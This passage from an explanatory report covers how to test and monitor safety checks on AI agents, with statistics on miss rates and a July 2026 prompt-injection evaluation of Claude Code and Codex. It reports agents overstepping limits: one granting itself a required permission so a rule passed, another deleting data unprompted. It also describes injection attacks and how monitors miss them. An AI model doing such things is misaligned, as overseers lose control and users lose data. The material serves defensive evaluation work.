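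1. Choose cases for each kind of irreversible action, and include honest mistakes as well as attacks. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents, start with an attacker, but Kumar and colleagues' registry has 92 safety failures without one. The PocketOS deletion had no attacker either.
2. Pair each case with a harmless twin, such as deleting a volume that has a surviving copy, so that the test also measures false alarms.
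3. Run the harmful version in an isolated copy with the check switched off. If nothing bad happens there, a clean result with the check on is no evidence for the check.
4. Make the program that carries out actions refuse every planted request, even if the check allows it. Neither the agent nor the checker should be able to see which requests these are.
5. Mix the cases into normal work without announcing when they will come.
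6. Count misses and false alarms separately for each kind of action.

Somebody other than the check's designers should write the test cases. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that tests designed against a specification will make it look better than it is. Their check, which supervises a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuations, stopped all nine of their hand-written attacks and allowed all nine harmless cases. They then had a program generate hundreds of variants with different distances, delays and permissions, and found that the check wrongly refused all 33 harmless cases in which the agent had obtained permission before opening a data channel. The hand-written tests had missed this fault because the agent never had permission in the attack on that channel.

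Planting cases also changes the miss rate it measures, because a reviewer who meets a planted case every week will probably look harder than one who meets a real harmful request once a year. The measured rate is then lower than the rate would be if the company stopped planting cases, which is a good reason to continue.

### How many cases are enough

If a check misses a share m of harmful proposals, the chance that it catches n independent cases in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for m gives an upper bound of about 3 ÷ n, the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score at 95 per cent confidence. The table gives the number of planted cases a company needs.

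| To show a miss rate below | If the check catches every case | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 14 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to draw harmful output from a model. If the true rate of harmful output is one in a thousand, a set of 520 prompts will produce none 59 per cent of the time. If the rate is one in a hundred, that happens only 0.5 per cent of the time. Kaur concludes that present tests are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

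Estimating a miss rate also takes more cases than people usually expect. The 52 cases in Anthropic's March test only narrowed the classifier's miss rate to roughly 9 to 30 per cent. If one action in a hundred is harmful and each harmful action loses $50,000, the ones the classifier misses would cost an average of $45 to $150 per action checked. Narrowing the range to about 12 to 22 per cent would take some 220 cases.

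All of this assumes that the cases are independent, and repeated runs of one case usually aren't. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memory, observed none of the events it was counting in 141 trials. Earlier drafts gave an upper bound of 2.65 per cent on the event rate. But the trials came from only nine configurations, and the result could not vary within a configuration. Counting configurations instead of trials raises the bound to 29.9 per cent.

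Most tests fall between those two extremes. Kaur corrects for this with the formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to 2.2 effective votes, applying it to repeated runs of one case instead of to judges. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents on simulated office work, measured a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task. At that correlation, ten runs of one case provide about as much information as two independent cases.

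### Failures nobody thought to plant

A company can plant only the failures it has thought of. To estimate the chance of meeting a kind it hasn't yet seen, it can review records of ordinary sessions and count the kinds of failure that appear exactly once. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. Suppose staff review 300 sessions and find eleven kinds of failure, six of them only once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a method from 1953, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is 6 ÷ 300, or 2 per cent.

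A tester who recalculates the estimated probability of unknown unknowns after every session and stops when it looks low enough will stop too early too often. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound on this probability that remains valid whenever the tester stops. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated recalculation.

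The method needs sessions that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and somebody has to decide whether two failures are of the same kind. It also measures how often new kinds of failure occur, regardless of how serious they are, so a bound of 0.5 per cent may still include failures that delete the only copy of some data.

### The 720 attacks of July 2026

The test mentioned earlier, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded, covered prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the versions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, that were publicly available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have led to an irreversible action such as leaking sensitive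 data, financial fraud or credential phishing.

| Product | Model | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's latest models | no approvals | 0.09% on average |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review, an automated check | 5.83% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access, without that check | 19.03% |

The percentages fit 720 attempts for each model, since 5.83 per cent is 42 of 720.

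If all 720 attempts are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4 per cent. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is about 4 per cent. If the attempts are as correlated as those in *ClawsBench*, they are equivalent to about 135 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.2 per cent. That correlation comes from different tasks, so the last figure is only a rough guide.

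The row without approvals matters more than the choice of bound, because almost no attack worked on Anthropic's models even without a classifier. At a success rate of 0.09 per cent, a classifier that blocked nothing would still have scored perfectly against a given model about half the time. The test is therefore good evidence that these models resist these attacks, but it provides almost no evidence about how well auto mode works as a check. Anthropic says the results are best viewed as a measurement of the underlying model. The test is a better measurement of OpenAI's check, which cut successful attacks from 137 to 42 and so let through about 31 per cent of the attacks that worked without it.

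The test left out several things:

- The safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software.
- Attacks tuned to the models under test. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who can practise on the current product may do better.
- Mistakes and overreach by an agent that nobody is attacking.
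- Harmless twins. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate from this test.
- Later versions. OpenAI had released a new Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, and Anthropic said this could change the results.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps too, and noted that the published data are specific to Claude Code.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) responded on his weblog the day after the August announcement. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he wants more independent confirmation of the claim about prompt injection. He described an attack disguised as an ordinary step in setting up a project, and wrote that he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it. He also noted that the classifier had missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. He prefers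 to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher had got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80 per cent of attempts, and that Anthropic said the behaviour was as designed.

### Signs of a failing check

Between tests, a company can watch its ordinary records for signs that a check has stopped working.

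| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate near 100% | reviewers seldom refuse | whether there was anything to refuse |
| Very short review times | nobody could have read the request | that a slow reviewer did read it |
| Growing list of exemptions | the check covers less | whether the exempt actions do harm |
| Actions with no recorded decision | the check has a gap | gaps that no action has used yet |
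| Residuals that drift | the twin or the real system has changed | errors in actions nobody has carried out |

The approval rate becomes useful when compared with the rate for planted cases. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests, and the testers approved 86.4 per cent of obviously dangerous requests. Those were different people, but if one reviewer's two rates are that close, the content of a request hardly affects the reviewer's decision.

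Frequent blocking doesn't prove that a check works either. Anthropic reports that its classifier refuses at least one action in about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a customer, and calls this evidence that the classifier works. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one refusal, so false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure.

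Review times need to be compared with the length of the request. People read about four words a second, so nobody can read a 60-word request in two seconds. But a familiar command may need only a glance, and a ten-minute review may include time spent on something else.

Exemptions usually build up one at a time. Of the active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026, 5 per cent had a standing rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad because an interpreter can run any code. The share of users with a rule for shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and 62 per cent had either used the mode without approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but Anthropic says that any list of them will be incomplete, and the suspended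 rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. A company should count the irreversible actions that ran under an exemption last month, because one broad rule can exempt more actions than fifty narrow ones.

Staff can compare the storage provider's log, which lists every deletion, with the check's log, which lists every decision. A deletion without a matching decision bypassed the check.

The comparison reveals a gap only after an action has gone through it. In Kekatos and colleagues' own system, three of the five tools that could place a patient's record somewhere did so without being checked against the rule on permitted locations, and the researchers discovered each gap by a different accident. They then wrote a test that makes every tool that can place a record try to put one in a forbidden location, and fails unless the check refuses. The water company could do the same for every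 tool that can open a drain valve, including the maintenance scripts.

In the same study, the agent could grant itself the permission that a rule required. The log then showed a valid permission, and the action went ahead. The researchers now record who issued each permission and ignore any that came from the agent.

A simple calculation can help separate drift in the residuals from chance. The eight recorded fillings of the water tank had an average residual of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15 m. If the next eight average +0.20 m, the difference is more than two and a half times what chance would typically produce (0.15 × √(2 ÷ 8), or 0.075 m). Something has probably changed, perhaps the outlet, the tank or only the level sensor. This comparison covers only actions the check allows, because blocked actions produce no residual.

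### What the rules ask operators to record

The EU's AI Act will require testing and logging for high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. Article 12 requires the systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These articles don't set a maximum miss rate or require anyone to plant test cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are limited and lack standardisation, so an operator mostly has to choose its own standard.

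Kaur's reporting template for tests of models is a reasonable start. Adapted to a pre-execution check, the record of each test would contain:

- the kind of action and the kind of harm
- the exact number of cases and of misses, and the same for the harmless twins
- whether a "case" is a scenario or a single run, and how many runs each scenario had
- the upper bound, with repeated runs taken into account
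- the result with the check switched off
- the miss rate the company had decided in advance to accept

The record should also include the versions of the agent, the checker and its rules, because a result may not hold after any of them changes. When staff repair a check that failed a test, they need to test it on new cases, since passing the old ones shows only that the repair covers those cases.

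Few published tests would meet this standard. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures about leading AI models and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials. None of the nine reported how strongly repeated trials depended on each other.
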